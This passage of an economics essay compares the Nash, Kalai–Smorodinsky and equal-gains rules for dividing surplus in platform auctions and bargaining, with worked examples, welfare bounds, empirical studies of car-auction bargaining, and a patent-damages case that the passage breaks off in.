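Even a platform that accepted the rule would be tempted to break it. Suppose the lottery gives the item to a bidder who values it at 0.3, while another values it at 0.9. The platform and the second bidder both get nothing, so they would each be better off if the platform quietly sold the item to the second bidder for 0.5.

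*Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) mainly requires that an outcome be stable, meaning that the seller and some of the buyers can't do better by leaving the auction and trading among themselves. The paper opens with the US government's 2016–17 auction of television frequencies to mobile carriers. In one area of Illinois and Wisconsin, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid a total of $12.2 million for the blocks they received and paid nothing. The auction used a version of the second-price auction for several items, which charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because the winner takes part. Dish Network had bid about $237,000 for a block that U.S. Cellular got free. The government could have sold that block to Dish for less than Dish's bid, and both would have gained.

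In a stable outcome, no buyer gets more than her marginal contribution, the amount by which her presence raises the total surplus. When the platform sells one item, the highest bidder's marginal contribution is the gap between the two highest values, and everyone else's is zero. With nine bidders whose values are uniform, that gap averages 0.1. The two-sided solution gives the bidders 0.25 and the per-participant solution gives them 0.45, so neither is stable.

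Maniyar also looks for the most equal of the stable divisions and treats the seller as one of the parties. For a single item, the winner pays the second-highest value or half of their own value, whichever is larger. With nine bidders whose values are drawn uniformly, this raises the platform's average revenue by only 0.0002 over the plain auction. Requiring stability therefore leaves almost no room to share the surplus more equally when many people want the same item.

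This is a serious practical objection to the lottery, but it has little bearing on whether the lottery is fair. It also assumes that the platform and the bidders know one another's values. A platform that promises to bid out every item by published rules may have good reasons to keep that promise, though someone has to be able to check that it does. The two-bid auction is somewhat easier to defend against this objection than the lottery, since the winner almost always pays well above zero.

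### Why each side gets at least half of its ideal

The two-sided solution has a guarantee that holds for any distribution of values. Each side's ideal payoff, R* or S*, is the most it could get from any truthful mechanism. The proof uses the supporting line from Nash's theorem, which touches the feasible set at the Nash point (R, S).

1. Every feasible pair of payoffs (x, y) satisfies x/R + y/S ≤ 2.
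2. The platform's ideal payoff is feasible and leaves the buyers with at least zero, so R*/R ≤ 2, which means that R is at least R*/2. In the same way, S is at least S*/2.
3. The mechanism with the highest welfare gives the platform at most R* and the buyers at most S*, so R + S ≥ (R* + S*)/2 is at least half of the highest welfare.

In the example with one buyer, the platform gets 75% of its ideal payoff and the buyer gets 56%. With nine uniform bidders, the platform gets 62% and the bidders get exactly 50%, so the guarantee that each side gets at least 50% cannot be improved.

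Babaioff and colleagues reach the same result for one seller and one buyer by a different route. Their argument shows how Nash's rule protects a side that is doing badly. If a mechanism gives the platform only a quarter of its ideal payoff, using the platform's favourite mechanism instead one time in three doubles its average payoff to half of the ideal, while the buyer keeps at least two-thirds of the earlier surplus. The product of their payoffs rises by at least a third, so the original mechanism can't have been the Nash solution. Some mixture of this kind raises the product whenever either side gets less than half of its ideal.

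The welfare bound is also tight. Babaioff and colleagues construct a buyer who usually has a moderate value and, very rarely, an enormous one, K. Charging K earns the platform far more than any lower price, even though the buyer almost never accepts, but it loses nearly all the welfare, which comes from the moderate values. The Nash solution has to give the platform half of its ideal revenue, and it can do so only by setting a price the buyer will usually reject about half the time. Welfare therefore falls towards 50% of the maximum as K grows. In this example, the platform's ideal revenue is the square root of ln K and the highest welfare is about ln K, so K has to be extremely large before the platform's share becomes negligible.

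So far the platform's own value for the item has been common knowledge. If it is private, as when a platform resells for people who know their own costs, even the best truthful mechanism may lose some of the gains from trade. Babaioff and colleagues therefore measure their 50% against what the best truthful mechanism can achieve. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) proves that this mechanism always preserves at least half of the full gains, and that no higher fraction is possible in general. Together, these results guarantee that the Nash solution keeps at least a quarter of the full gains. When the seller's cost and the buyer's value both satisfy the monotone hazard rate condition (MHR), *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* improves this to 1/(e − 1), or about 58%.

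The proof does not carry over to the per-participant solution, because with n bidders the line becomes x/R + n × y/S ≤ n + 1. This guarantees the bidders n/(n + 1) of their ideal payoff, but the platform only 1/(n + 1) of its own. With nine bidders, these fractions are 90% and 10%. If the bidders' ideal payoff is small relative to the item's value, welfare can be very low even though they get almost all of that payoff.

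### When the plain auction is nearly the answer

The guarantee improves when values are both regular and anti-MHR. In this case, a few bidders may have very high values, and the frontier consists of second-price auctions with reserves. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* proves that, with n bidders, both Nash solutions then achieve at least (n − 1)/n of the highest welfare, which is about 89% with nine bidders and 99% with a hundred.

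For these distributions, the plain second-price auction gives the bidders their ideal payoff S* and the platform at least (n − 1)/n of its ideal payoff R*. Its Nash product is therefore at least (n − 1)/n of R* × S*. The two-sided solution maximizes this product, so its product is at least as large. Since S is at most S*, R must be at least (n − 1)/n of R*, and the same reasoning gives the bound for S. Adding the two gives the bound on welfare. In the per-participant solution, the bidders' payoff enters the product n times, so the same loss in their payoff lowers the product by more, and the bound on S is tighter.

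Actual results are often much better than the bound. The payoffs for nine bidders are listed below, with the platform's first and the share of the highest welfare in brackets.

| Distribution of values | Two-sided solution | Per-participant solution |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5, 0.25 (83%) | 0.1, 0.45 (61%) |
| Exponential with average 1 | 1.83, 1 (100%) | 1.83, 1 (100%) |
| Chance of exceeding x is 1/(1 + x)² | 1.70, 2.70 (almost 100%) | 1.70, 2.70 (100%) |

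In the exponential row, both solutions are the plain auction. In the bottom row, the per-participant solution is the plain auction, and the two-sided solution adds a reserve of about 0.23 because the platform has the smaller payoff. All nine bids fall below that reserve only about once in 18,000 auctions, so the reserve has almost no effect in practice.

In the exponential case, the platform keeps 1.83 of the total surplus of 2.83, even though the per-participant product has nine factors for the bidders and only one for the platform. The heavier weight on the bidders has no effect because the plain auction already gives them their ideal payoff.

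### The worst case under MHR

Uniform values belong to the MHR class, but the per-participant solution can do very badly for some distributions in that class. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* gives an example with n bidders, where the chance that a bidder's value is below v is 1 − exp(−v²) for v up to a cap of ½√(ln n), and any higher value is replaced by the cap. As n grows, the two-sided solution's share of the highest possible welfare approaches 50%, and the per-participant solution's share approaches zero.

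With a million bidders, the cap is 1.86, and about 32,000 bidders have exactly that value. In a second-price auction, one of them wins and pays 1.86, because the second-highest bid is the same. The platform gets the entire value of the item, and the bidders get nothing. The bidders can keep some of the value only if competition is weaker, but then the platform has less information about who values the item most. A free lottery removes competition altogether and gives the bidders the average value, 0.88, which is less than half of the 1.86 that the auction created.

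The two-sided solution gives the platform's side and the bidders' side equal weight, so the platform sells at a high price about half the time and holds a lottery the rest. When the cap is very large, the lottery adds almost nothing to welfare, so total welfare is about half of what the auction alone would create. The per-participant solution gives the bidders' side a million times the platform's weight, so the platform almost always holds the lottery, and welfare is about what the lottery alone would create.

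We can learn little about auctions of ordinary size from the result for very large n, because the cap grows extremely slowly. For this distribution, the two solutions give the following shares of the highest welfare.

| Bidders | Highest possible value | Two-sided solution | Per-participant solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.74 | 93% | 86% |
| 1 million | 1.86 | 77% | 47% |
| 10¹³⁶ | 8.85 | 57% | 10% |

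The per-participant solution falls to 10% only with about 10¹³⁶ bidders, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. With nine bidders, both solutions do better under this distribution than under the uniform one, where they achieve 83% and 61%. With a million bidders and uniform values, the figures would be 75% and 50%, close to the row for a million above. A realistic platform that uses the per-participant solution therefore risks losing about half the welfare and nearly all the revenue, even when values are uniform.

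## Comparing the Nash split with other fairness criteria

Nash's rule has two serious alternatives. The Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solution picks the point on the Pareto frontier where both sides get the same fraction of their ideal payoff, the most each could get. The equal-gains, or egalitarian, solution picks the highest point where both sides gain the same amount. Ehud Kalai and Roger Myerson each introduced the egalitarian solution in 1977.

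The Nash, KS and equal-gains rules all split a surplus of 100 equally when each side's utility is the money it receives, but they disagree when the sellers are risk-averse. Suppose the platform gets p, the sellers get s, and the sellers' utility is √s. Nash's rule then gives the platform 66.7. The platform's ideal is 100 and the sellers' ideal is a utility of 10, so the KS solution solves p/100 = √s/10 with p + s = 100, which gives the platform 61.8 and the sellers 38.2. Equal gains requires p = √s, which gives the platform only 9.5. That figure depends on the units of utility. Multiplying the sellers' utility by ten doesn't change their preferences, but it raises the platform's share to 61.8. Equal gains therefore makes sense only when a unit means the same thing to both sides, as it does with money.

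| Rule | Nash axiom it drops | Axiom it adds | What it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | None | None | The trade-off near the chosen point |
| KS | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If a side could get more than before at every payoff the other might demand, it does not end up with less | Each side's ideal payoff |
| Equal gains | Invariance to rescaling | If the feasible set grows, neither side ends up with less | A common unit |

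### The dispute over independence

Suppose a platform and its sellers choose among three contracts and cannot pay each other. One contract gives each side 75, another gives the platform 100 and the sellers nothing, and the third does the reverse. They can also draw lots among the three. Nash's rule picks the contract that gives each side 75.

Now suppose a new contract gives the platform 100 and the sellers 70. Whatever positive payoff the platform demands, the sellers can now get more than before. If it demands 100, for instance, they can get 70 instead of nothing. Yet Nash's rule lowers the sellers' payoff from 75 to 70, because it maximizes the product of the two payoffs, and 100 × 70 = 7,000 is more than 75 × 75 = 5,625. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to Nash's rule with an example in these proportions. Their own solution gives each side 76.9.

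A defender of Nash's rule can reply that the invention improved both sides' options, but the platform's more. When they move from 76.9 each to the new contract, the sellers lose 9% and the platform gains 30%. Under Nash's rule, a small proportional loss to one side is acceptable if it brings the other a larger proportional gain.

If monotonicity replaces independence, the KS rule is the only one that satisfies the axioms. The proof starts from a smaller set than the actual one, whereas Nash's starts from a larger one. Rescale the payoffs so that each side's ideal is 1, and call the KS point (k, k). Take the smaller set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1). It is symmetric, so any rule that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality picks (k, k) there. If either side can throw away some of its payoff, the actual feasible set contains this smaller one. The two sets have the same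 ideals, so by monotonicity neither side gets less than k in the actual set. Since (k, k) lies on the frontier, the rule must pick it.

A drawback of this axiom is that outcomes nobody would choose can affect the split. Under the KS solution, a regulator's cap of 60 on the platform's share cuts that share from 50 to 37.5, although the platform would not have received more than 60 anyway. There is also a moral objection to basing shares on ideal payoffs. A platform's ideal payoff is what it would take if it could dictate the terms, and it is hard to see why that power should give anyone a claim to the surplus.

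### One buyer

Each fairness rule gives a different price for a single buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. The platform's ideal payoff is 0.25, at the monopoly price, and the buyer's is 0.5, at a price of zero.

| Rule | Price | Revenue | Buyer's surplus | Welfare | Fraction of ideal: platform, buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 64%, 64% |
| Nash | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.281 | 0.469 | 75%, 56% |
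| Equal gains | 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 89%, 44% |
| Monopoly | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 100%, 25% |

Setting p(1 − p)/0.25 equal to (1 − p)² gives 4p = 1 − p, so the KS price is 0.20. Raising the price from 0.20 to 0.21 would increase the platform's payoff by 3.7% and cut the buyer's by 2.5%. The Nash price is 0.25, where a small increase would raise the platform's payoff and cut the buyer's by the same percentage. The KS solution depends on the payoffs at the two ends of the frontier, not on this trade-off.

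Peitler's preferred rule, which maximises the sum of the two fractions in the last column, also gives a price of 1/3 here, but this match is a coincidence that disappears with more bidders.

Babaioff and colleagues point out a practical advantage of the KS condition. A regulator can require only that both sides get the same fraction of their ideals and let the platform choose any mechanism that complies. Because the condition ties the two payoffs together, the platform can raise its own only by raising the buyer's, so its most profitable choice is the KS solution. A regulator who wanted the Nash split would have to prescribe it directly. Either way, the regulator needs to know how buyers' values are distributed.

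The condition has to compare averages. Babaioff and colleagues show that if it had to hold for each value a buyer might have, or in each transaction, only a mechanism in which nobody ever trades could satisfy it.

### Nine bidders

With nine uniform bidders, the ideals are R = 0.8 for the platform and S = 0.5 for the bidders. Setting R/0.8 equal to S/0.5 on the line R + 2S = 1 gives R = 0.444 and S = 0.278, so each side gets 56% of its ideal.

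| Rule | Revenue | Bidders' surplus | Welfare | Share of the highest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided Nash | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 83% |
| KS | 0.444 | 0.278 | 0.722 | 80% |
| Equal gains | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 74% |
| Per-participant Nash | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 61% |

The KS solution gives buyers more than the two-sided Nash solution does in both examples. With one buyer, this raises welfare because a lower price means more sales. With nine bidders, it lowers welfare because the platform has to hold more lotteries. For uniform values, the two-sided Nash solution preserves more welfare than the KS solution whenever there is more than one bidder. The gap is widest with three bidders, where the Nash solution is the plain auction and preserves all the welfare, while the KS solution preserves 90%. Peitler's rule would choose the plain auction for nine bidders too, which would leave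 them 0.1.

The dispute over independence also matters here. Suppose a lender requires the platform to average at least 0.3 per item. This rules out the free lottery and lowers the most the bidders can get from 0.5 to 0.35. The Nash split does not change, but the KS solution cuts the bidders' surplus from 0.278 to 0.233, even though its original split earned the platform 0.444 and already met the lender's requirement.

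### How equal gains can waste the surplus

Babaioff and colleagues reject equal gains, which looks like the most natural standard of fairness, because it can destroy nearly all the welfare. Their example is again the buyer whose value is at least p with probability 1/p, up to a maximum K. Every price from 1 to K earns the platform 1, and no mechanism earns it more. Equal gains therefore limits the total to at most 2, while the buyer's average value is 1 + ln K, which grows without limit as K does.

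For K = 1,000, the buyer's average surplus at a price of p is ln(1,000/p). The two gains are equal when this is 1, which happens at a price of about 368. The buyer accepts that price about once in 368 times, and the two sides together gain 2 out of a possible 7.9.

This example is less damaging than it looks. At a price of 1, the platform gains 1 and the buyer gains 6.9. Requiring equal gains would reduce the buyer's gain by 5.9 without increasing the platform's. A rule that maximises the smaller of the two gains could choose a price of 1 and avoid this loss. The other two rules also avoid it, with Nash's rule setting the price at 1 and the KS rule at about 0.89.

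The gentler rule of maximizing the smaller gain fails when the buyer very rarely has an enormous value, K. The most the platform can earn is then the square root of ln K, and the price that earns it leaves the buyer with no gain. The smaller gain is largest when the two gains are equal, so the total is at most twice that square root, compared with a possible total of about ln K. When ln K is 100, the rule keeps at most 20% of the welfare, and the share falls towards zero as K grows. The objection to equal gains therefore still holds, although showing this takes an extreme distribution of buyer values.

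### How much welfare the KS condition preserves

The KS condition avoids this problem because it measures each side against its own ideal. Babaioff and colleagues prove that, for any seller and any buyer, some mechanism satisfying the condition achieves at least half the welfare of the best truthful mechanism. They start by tossing a fair coin between the platform's favourite mechanism and the buyer's, which gives each side at least half of its ideal. If one side gets a larger fraction than the other, they shift the odds towards the other side's favourite until the fractions match. This only raises the smaller fraction, so both sides still get at least half of their ideals. The two ideals add up to at least the welfare of the best truthful mechanism, so the final mix achieves at least half of that welfare.

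With one uniform buyer, this method charges the monopoly price with probability 4/7 and nothing otherwise, which gives each side 57% of its ideal. A single price of 0.2 gives each side 64%. But for the buyer with the rare enormous value, Babaioff and colleagues show that any single price satisfying the KS condition loses almost all the welfare, while a random choice between prices keeps half.

The guarantees are much stronger when the buyer's distribution is regular or MHR, and a single posted price is then enough. The table below covers one buyer and a platform with no other use for the item. The last column applies Nash's rule to the distribution that limits the KS guarantee.

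| Buyer's distribution | KS condition keeps at least | KS condition can keep no more than, in a bad case | Nash's rule in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Regular | 85.1% | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| MHR | 91.3% | 94.4% | 93.1% |

In the bad regular case, the buyer's value is at least v with probability 25/(24v + 25), up to a cap of 25. The KS price is about 1.92, which the buyer rejects nearly two times in three, and each side gets 68% of its ideal. In the bad MHR case, values follow an exponential distribution with average e (about 2.72), capped at e. The KS price is about 0.80, and each side gets 60% of its ideal.

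The 85.1% and 91.3% come from a numerical calculation. Babaioff and colleagues first showed that a few numbers, such as how often the buyer accepts the monopoly price, describe the worst possible distribution. They then treated the problem as a game in which an opponent picks those numbers to minimize welfare. The true worst cases lie between the two middle columns.

### The KS solution with many buyers

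*Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* extends the analysis to auctions, again measuring the buyers as one side. Let α be the fraction of their ideal that buyers get under the platform's favourite auction, and let β be the fraction of its ideal that the platform gets under the buyers' favourite mechanism. Choosing between the two mechanisms at random, with odds that equalise the fractions, gives each side

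(1 − αβ) / (2 − α − β)

of its ideal. This is never less than one half, so *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* obtains the 50% bound for any distribution and any number of buyers.

The bound improves when values are regular and anti-MHR, because the plain second-price auction is then the best mechanism for buyers, and β is at least (n − 1)/n with n buyers. Substituting this value and α = 0 gives a bound of n/(n + 1), so the KS solution keeps at least 90% of the welfare with nine bidders. Under MHR, by contrast, the guarantee can fall to 50% as the number of buyers grows, in the same example where the Nash solutions perform badly.

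Selling more units helps. Suppose a platform has m identical units and n buyers who each want one, with MHR values. The paper proves that the KS solution keeps at least the smaller of these two fractions, where τ = m/n:

(2 − ln τ)/(2 − 2 ln τ) and (e − 1)/e + 1/(e + e²τ).

With nine buyers, the guarantee is 66% for one unit, 78% for five and 73% for nine. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* attributes the rise and fall to bargaining power. The platform dominates when units are scarce, the buyers dominate when there is one for everybody, and equalising the two fractions distorts the allocation most at these extremes. The formula probably exaggerates the fall, because when every buyer can have a unit, the market is nine separate one-buyer markets, and the 91.3% guarantee applies to each.

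### Is the KS solution more robust?

*Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* concludes that the KS solution is the more robust fairness criterion when the two sides of a market differ greatly, because it always keeps half the welfare, whereas the Nash solution can lose almost all of it. But the paper compares a Nash solution that counts each participant as a separate party with a KS solution that counts all the bidders as one.

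The two-sided Nash solution, which counts parties the same way as the KS solution, does nearly as well in the paper's theorems. Both can fall to 50% but no lower. For regular and anti-MHR values, the two-sided Nash solution guarantees (n − 1)/n, while the KS solution guarantees n/(n + 1). With nine bidders, these guarantees are 89% and 90%, and with a hundred they differ by a hundredth of a percentage point.

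One can also apply the KS condition to each bidder separately. With nine uniform bidders, a bidder's own ideal is to get the item free whatever the others bid, which is worth 0.5 on average. If all ten parties get the same fraction of their ideals, each gets about 10%. The platform then earns 0.082, less than the 0.1 it gets under the per-participant Nash solution, and the bidders gain 0.459 in total. In the bad MHR example with many bidders, this version of the KS condition holds the platform to about 1/(n + 1) of its ideal, and the share of welfare it keeps shrinks towards zero.

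The fragility therefore comes from counting each participant as a separate party. A platform that treats its participants as one party gives up little welfare in the worst case by choosing Nash's rule over the KS solution, and with uniform values and several bidders, Nash's rule preserves more welfare. The other reasons to prefer one rule are its axioms and ease of use. Babaioff and colleagues favour the KS condition partly because it states explicitly what is fair, whereas the fairness of maximising a product is implicit. That helps when a platform has to explain its split to people who don't know bargaining theory. "Each side gets 56% of the most it could have had" is easier to understand than a product of two averages.

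### When the rules agree

Babaioff and colleagues note that every symmetric bargaining solution splits the gain equally when the platform knows the buyer's value. If the platform knew the values of nine bidders, it would sell to the highest bidder at half that bidder's value, and each side would average 0.45 under the KS, two-sided Nash or equal-gains solution. The choice among these solutions matters in an auction mainly because the bidders' values are private.

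Even when payoffs are money, the rules agree only if each side could, in principle, take the whole surplus. If the platform can't see the bidders' values but may pay them equal rebates, Nash's rule and equal gains both give each side 0.45. But the platform can earn at most 0.8, while the bidders could get the full 0.9, so the KS solution gives the platform 0.424 and the bidders 0.476.

Chau and Elbassioni (2015), in *Quantifying Inefficiency of Fair Cost-Sharing Mechanisms for Sharing Economy*, study travellers who form groups to share taxis or hotel rooms, and measure each person's gain by what they save compared with travelling alone. They prove a bound on how far the total cost can rise above its minimum when people choose their own groups. The same bound holds for the equal-gains and Nash rules, and it grows slightly faster than the square root of the largest group size allowed.

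Suppose three people would pay 100, 100 and 10 for separate taxis, or 100 in total for a shared one. Together they save 110 by sharing. An equal split would save each of them 36.7, so the third passenger would ride free and collect 26.7 from the others. If nobody may be paid to ride, that passenger can save at most 10. Nash's rule then gives savings of 50, 50 and 10, and so does a version of equal gains that raises the smallest saving as far as possible before raising the others. The KS solution gives 52.4, 52.4 and 5.2, because it gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could save.

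## Setting the bargaining weights

Without symmetry, Nash's other axioms still narrow the choice to rules that maximise

(p − a)^α × (s − b)^(1 − α),

where p and s are the payoffs of the platform and the participants' side, a and b are what they get without a deal, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The exponents are the bargaining weights, and weights of ½ each give the standard solution. When payoffs are money and V is the total the parties earn together, the platform's weight is simply its share of the surplus:

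p = a + α(V − a − b).

If neither side could earn anything alone, a platform with a bargaining weight of 0.3 gets 30 of the 100 it earns with its four sellers. If the platform could earn 10 alone and the sellers could earn 30 in total without it, the platform gets 10 + 0.3 × (100 − 10 − 30) = 28.

On a curved frontier, the weights determine how the rule trades one side's percentage gain against the other's percentage loss. With α = 0.75, a 1% gain for the platform offsets a 3% loss for the participants. The argument that guaranteed each side half of its ideal payoff in an auction also shows that, with unequal weights, the platform gets at least a fraction α of its ideal payoff and the participants get at least 1 − α of theirs.

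One can choose a weight by counting participants or by measuring their size, for instance by the energy each uses. Economists more often infer the weight from an observed price.

### Reading a price as a weight

With one uniform buyer and a price of p, revenue is p(1 − p) and the buyer's surplus is (1 − p)²/2. Apart from a constant, the weighted product is

p^α × (1 − p)^α × (1 − p)^(2 − 2α) = p^α × (1 − p)^(2 − α).

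Its logarithm is α ln p + (2 − α) ln(1 − p), and setting the derivative to zero gives α/p = (2 − α)/(1 − p). Multiplying out, the αp terms cancel, which leaves

p = α/2.

The two-sided solution in *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* has equal weights, so its price is 0.25. A weight of 1 gives the monopoly price of 0.5. A weight of 0.4 gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky price of 0.2, and a weight of 2/3 gives the equal-gains price of 1/3.

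The formula also gives the weight implied by a price. A platform that charges 0.4 acts as if it had a weight of 0.8. This weight summarizes the price and can help predict how it would change. If the platform later found another customer who would pay 0.2 for the item, and its weight stayed at 0.8, its price would rise to 0.52.

An observer who calculates the weight from the price can't use the weight to defend the price, because every price from 0 to 0.5 corresponds to some weight, including the price a monopolist would choose. To justify a price of 0.4, the platform would need a reason, independent of its current price, for setting the weight at 0.8.

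The inferred weight also depends on the rest of the model. If the platform could get 0.2 for the item elsewhere, its price would be 0.2 + 0.4α, so a price of 0.4 would imply a weight of 0.5. If instead the buyer's value could be anything up to 2, the price would equal α, and 0.4 would imply a weight of 0.4. Ignoring risk aversion can also distort the inferred weight. With equal weights, the platform got 66.7 of the 100 when its sellers disliked risk, but someone who assumed that both sides cared only about average income would infer a weight of two-thirds for the platform.

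In an auction, a range of weights may fit the same behaviour. With nine bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, the platform's average revenue equals its weight for weights up to 0.8. At 0.8 the platform runs the plain second-price auction, which is a corner of the frontier, and it stays there until its weight passes 8/9. A platform that runs plain second-price auctions could therefore have any weight from 0.8 to 8/9.

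### Patience and the risk of breakdown

A theory of negotiation can predict the weight without using the price. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, each side values money less the later it arrives. Suppose waiting one round multiplies the value of a payment by a fraction d for the platform and a fraction e for the sellers. Let x be the platform's share when it proposes and y the sellers' share when they propose.

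The platform offers the sellers just enough that they gain nothing by waiting for their own turn, so 1 − x = e × y. The sellers reason the same way, so 1 − y = d × x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − e) / (1 − de).

If the sides can exchange offers quickly, it hardly matters who goes first. Let r be the platform's yearly discount rate and q the sellers' rate. The platform's share then approaches

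α = q / (r + q).

Each side's weight in the Nash product can be set to the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Suppose the platform discounts the future at 5% a year and its sellers, who rely on expensive credit, at 15%. The platform's weight is then 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, so it gets 75 of a surplus of 100. If the sides take turns making one offer a month, the platform gets 75.2 when it goes first and 74.8 when the sellers do.

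The risk of breakdown, which Binmore and colleagues analysed alongside delay, has the same effect as impatience. If outside events end the talks at a yearly rate λ and leave both sides with nothing, the rate adds to each side's impatience:

α = (q + λ) / (r + q + 2λ).

With λ = 0.1, the platform's weight falls from 0.75 to 0.625. With λ = 1, which means talks last a year on average before breaking down, it falls to 0.52. A risk of breakdown that both sides share equally therefore brings their weights closer together. If the sellers fear a breakdown more than the platform does, their weight falls.

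The weights also depend on who makes the offers. Suppose the platform has a three-in-four chance of being chosen to propose in each round, and both sides are equally patient. The platform then gets 75 on average. If it makes every offer, as when it sets a take-it-or-leave-it commission for sellers, its weight is 1.

These models help explain why large companies do well in negotiations, but the weights they produce are a poor standard of fairness. In the example, the sellers get 25 instead of 50 because they are short of cash. An arbitrator could still use the theory to interpret equal weights as the result of a negotiation in which both sides could wait equally long and had the same chance to make offers.

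### Estimating weights from real bargaining

To estimate a weight from a negotiated price, a researcher has to know how large the surplus was, but negotiators usually hide what a deal is worth to them. Larsen and Zhang (2022), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, note that most empirical studies avoid this problem by assuming that both sides know the surplus and split it according to fixed Nash weights. Under that assumption, negotiations would never fail, because the two sides would agree whenever there was a surplus and would not start bargaining otherwise. In an earlier version of the paper, Larsen and Zhang (2021) report that about 30% of the attempted sales in their data failed.

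The data cover 131,443 used cars that banks, manufacturers, rental firms and other large owners offered to dealers at six US auction houses from 2007 to 2010. The seller of each car set a secret reserve price, and dealers then bid against one another. If the highest bid was below the reserve, the seller and the highest bidder could exchange offers by phone through an auction house employee.

Larsen and Zhang estimated what the cars were worth to the dealers from the auction prices, and what they were worth to the sellers from the reserves the sellers chose. A seller who raises the reserve is more likely to keep the car but expects less revenue, so the chosen reserve reflects how much the seller values the car relative to that revenue. If a slightly higher reserve would raise the chance of keeping the car by one percentage point and reduce expected revenue by $90, a seller who is indifferent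 to the change must value the car at about $9,000. With this method, Larsen and Zhang found that a seller with a reserve $300 below a car's market value would have accepted as much as $2,000 below market value.

They then compared the actual outcome with two extremes. In one, the dealer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the other, the seller makes the offer by running an auction with the best possible public reserve price. These are the average gains per car offered, in dollars.

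| | Seller's gain | Dealer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer makes the only offer | 799 | 1,135 | 1,933 |
| Actual bargaining | 1,251 | 957 | 2,208 |
| Seller makes the only offer | 1,531 | 647 | 2,178 |

The sellers' gain was 62% of the way from their worse extreme to their better one (452 out of 732), and the dealers' gain was 64% of the way. These estimates are too close for Larsen and Zhang to conclude that either side had more power.

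Unlike Nash weights, these percentages don't have to add up to 100. They add up to more here because actual bargaining created more value than a coin toss over who makes the only offer would have. The two measures can also differ a lot for the same deal. With one uniform buyer and a price of 0.25, the Nash weights are equal, but on Larsen and Zhang's scale the platform has 75% and the buyer 42%.

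The averages hide a large difference between types of seller. Car manufacturers got over 90% on this scale, and the dealers who bought from them got 4%. This is at least partly because more dealers compete for manufacturers' cars. An estimate from one kind of sale may therefore be a poor guide to another, even in the same building.

Other recent studies also find that power varies and that deals fail. In *Two-Sided Market Power in Firm-to-Firm Trade*, Alviarez, Fioretti and colleagues (2026) estimated a bargaining model on US import data and found that importers had substantial bargaining power over their foreign suppliers. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (2025) finds that, for the median product on eBay, 37% of negotiations fail when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. No choice of weights in a Nash product could reproduce this result, because the rule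 picks an agreement whenever both sides can gain from one.

### When the weight changes the total

When the platform and its four sellers divide a fixed 100, the weight affects only who gets what. The total also changes if the weight influences how many people join. Adachi and Tremblay (2019), in *Bargaining in Two-Sided Markets*, study a platform that connects consumers with firms, such as a games console and its developers. The platform announces an entry fee for firms and a price for consumers, then negotiates a second fee with each firm that pays to enter.

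The second fee maximizes a weighted Nash product of the platform's gain and the firm's gain. The platform's gain is the fee plus the extra consumer revenue that the firm's presence brings. The firm's gain is the benefit of reaching those consumers minus the fee. Neither gain includes the entry fee, because the firm has already paid it.

Suppose firms' benefits per consumer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and consumers' benefits per firm are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, perhaps because some consumers dislike advertising. Adachi and Tremblay's formulas then imply that, whatever the bargaining weight, consumers pay nothing to join and half of them join. The table scales the gains so that the total is 100 when the platform has no bargaining power over the second fee.

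| Platform's weight | Firms that join | Platform | Firms | Consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 66.7 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 122.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 0 | 50 | 150 |

A platform with a larger weight keeps more of the value that each firm creates, so it has more reason to attract firms. In the example, it cuts the entry fee by two-thirds when its weight rises from 0 to 0.5, and drops it altogether at a weight of 1. Consumers gain because there are more firms. Firms with small benefits from joining also gain, because they save more on the entry fee than they pay in the higher second fee, but firms with large benefits lose. Adachi and Tremblay report that these results largely hold when platforms compete.

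The effect of the platform's bargaining weight on total surplus depends on how the platform charges. With a single posted price and one buyer whose value is uniformly distributed, raising the weight from 0 to 1 cuts total surplus from 0.5 to 0.375 because the higher price makes the buyer less likely to buy. With nine bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, raising the weight from 0 to 0.8 increases total surplus from 0.5 to 0.9 because the platform gives the item away by lottery less often.

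*Intermediaries in Decentralized Markets* (Li, Murry and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar conflict in used-car sales. Dealers take more of the surplus per transaction than sellers do. But in simulations, policies that reduced the dealers' advantages made it harder for buyers and sellers to find each other, and total welfare fell. Neither result shows that the middleman's share is fair. In the table, the total rises by half while the firms lose everything, and the model doesn't require the platform to compensate them.

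### An equal split in court

In US patent cases, courts often estimate damages by asking what royalty the two companies would have agreed on just before the infringement began. Larsen and Zhang write that for many years the standard way to answer this was to assume a Nash split, typically 50–50.

The most important ruling against this practice came in VirnetX v. Cisco. The jury found that Apple, another defendant, had infringed the patents of VirnetX, a patent-licensing company, with its video-calling service FaceTime and with VPN On Demand, a feature that opens secure connections. VirnetX's damages expert, Roy Weinstein, used Nash's solution in two calculations for FaceTime.

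- **The camera.** Weinstein treated the front-facing camera on Apple's devices as a stand-in for FaceTime and estimated the profit from adding it. VirnetX's share came to $588 million.
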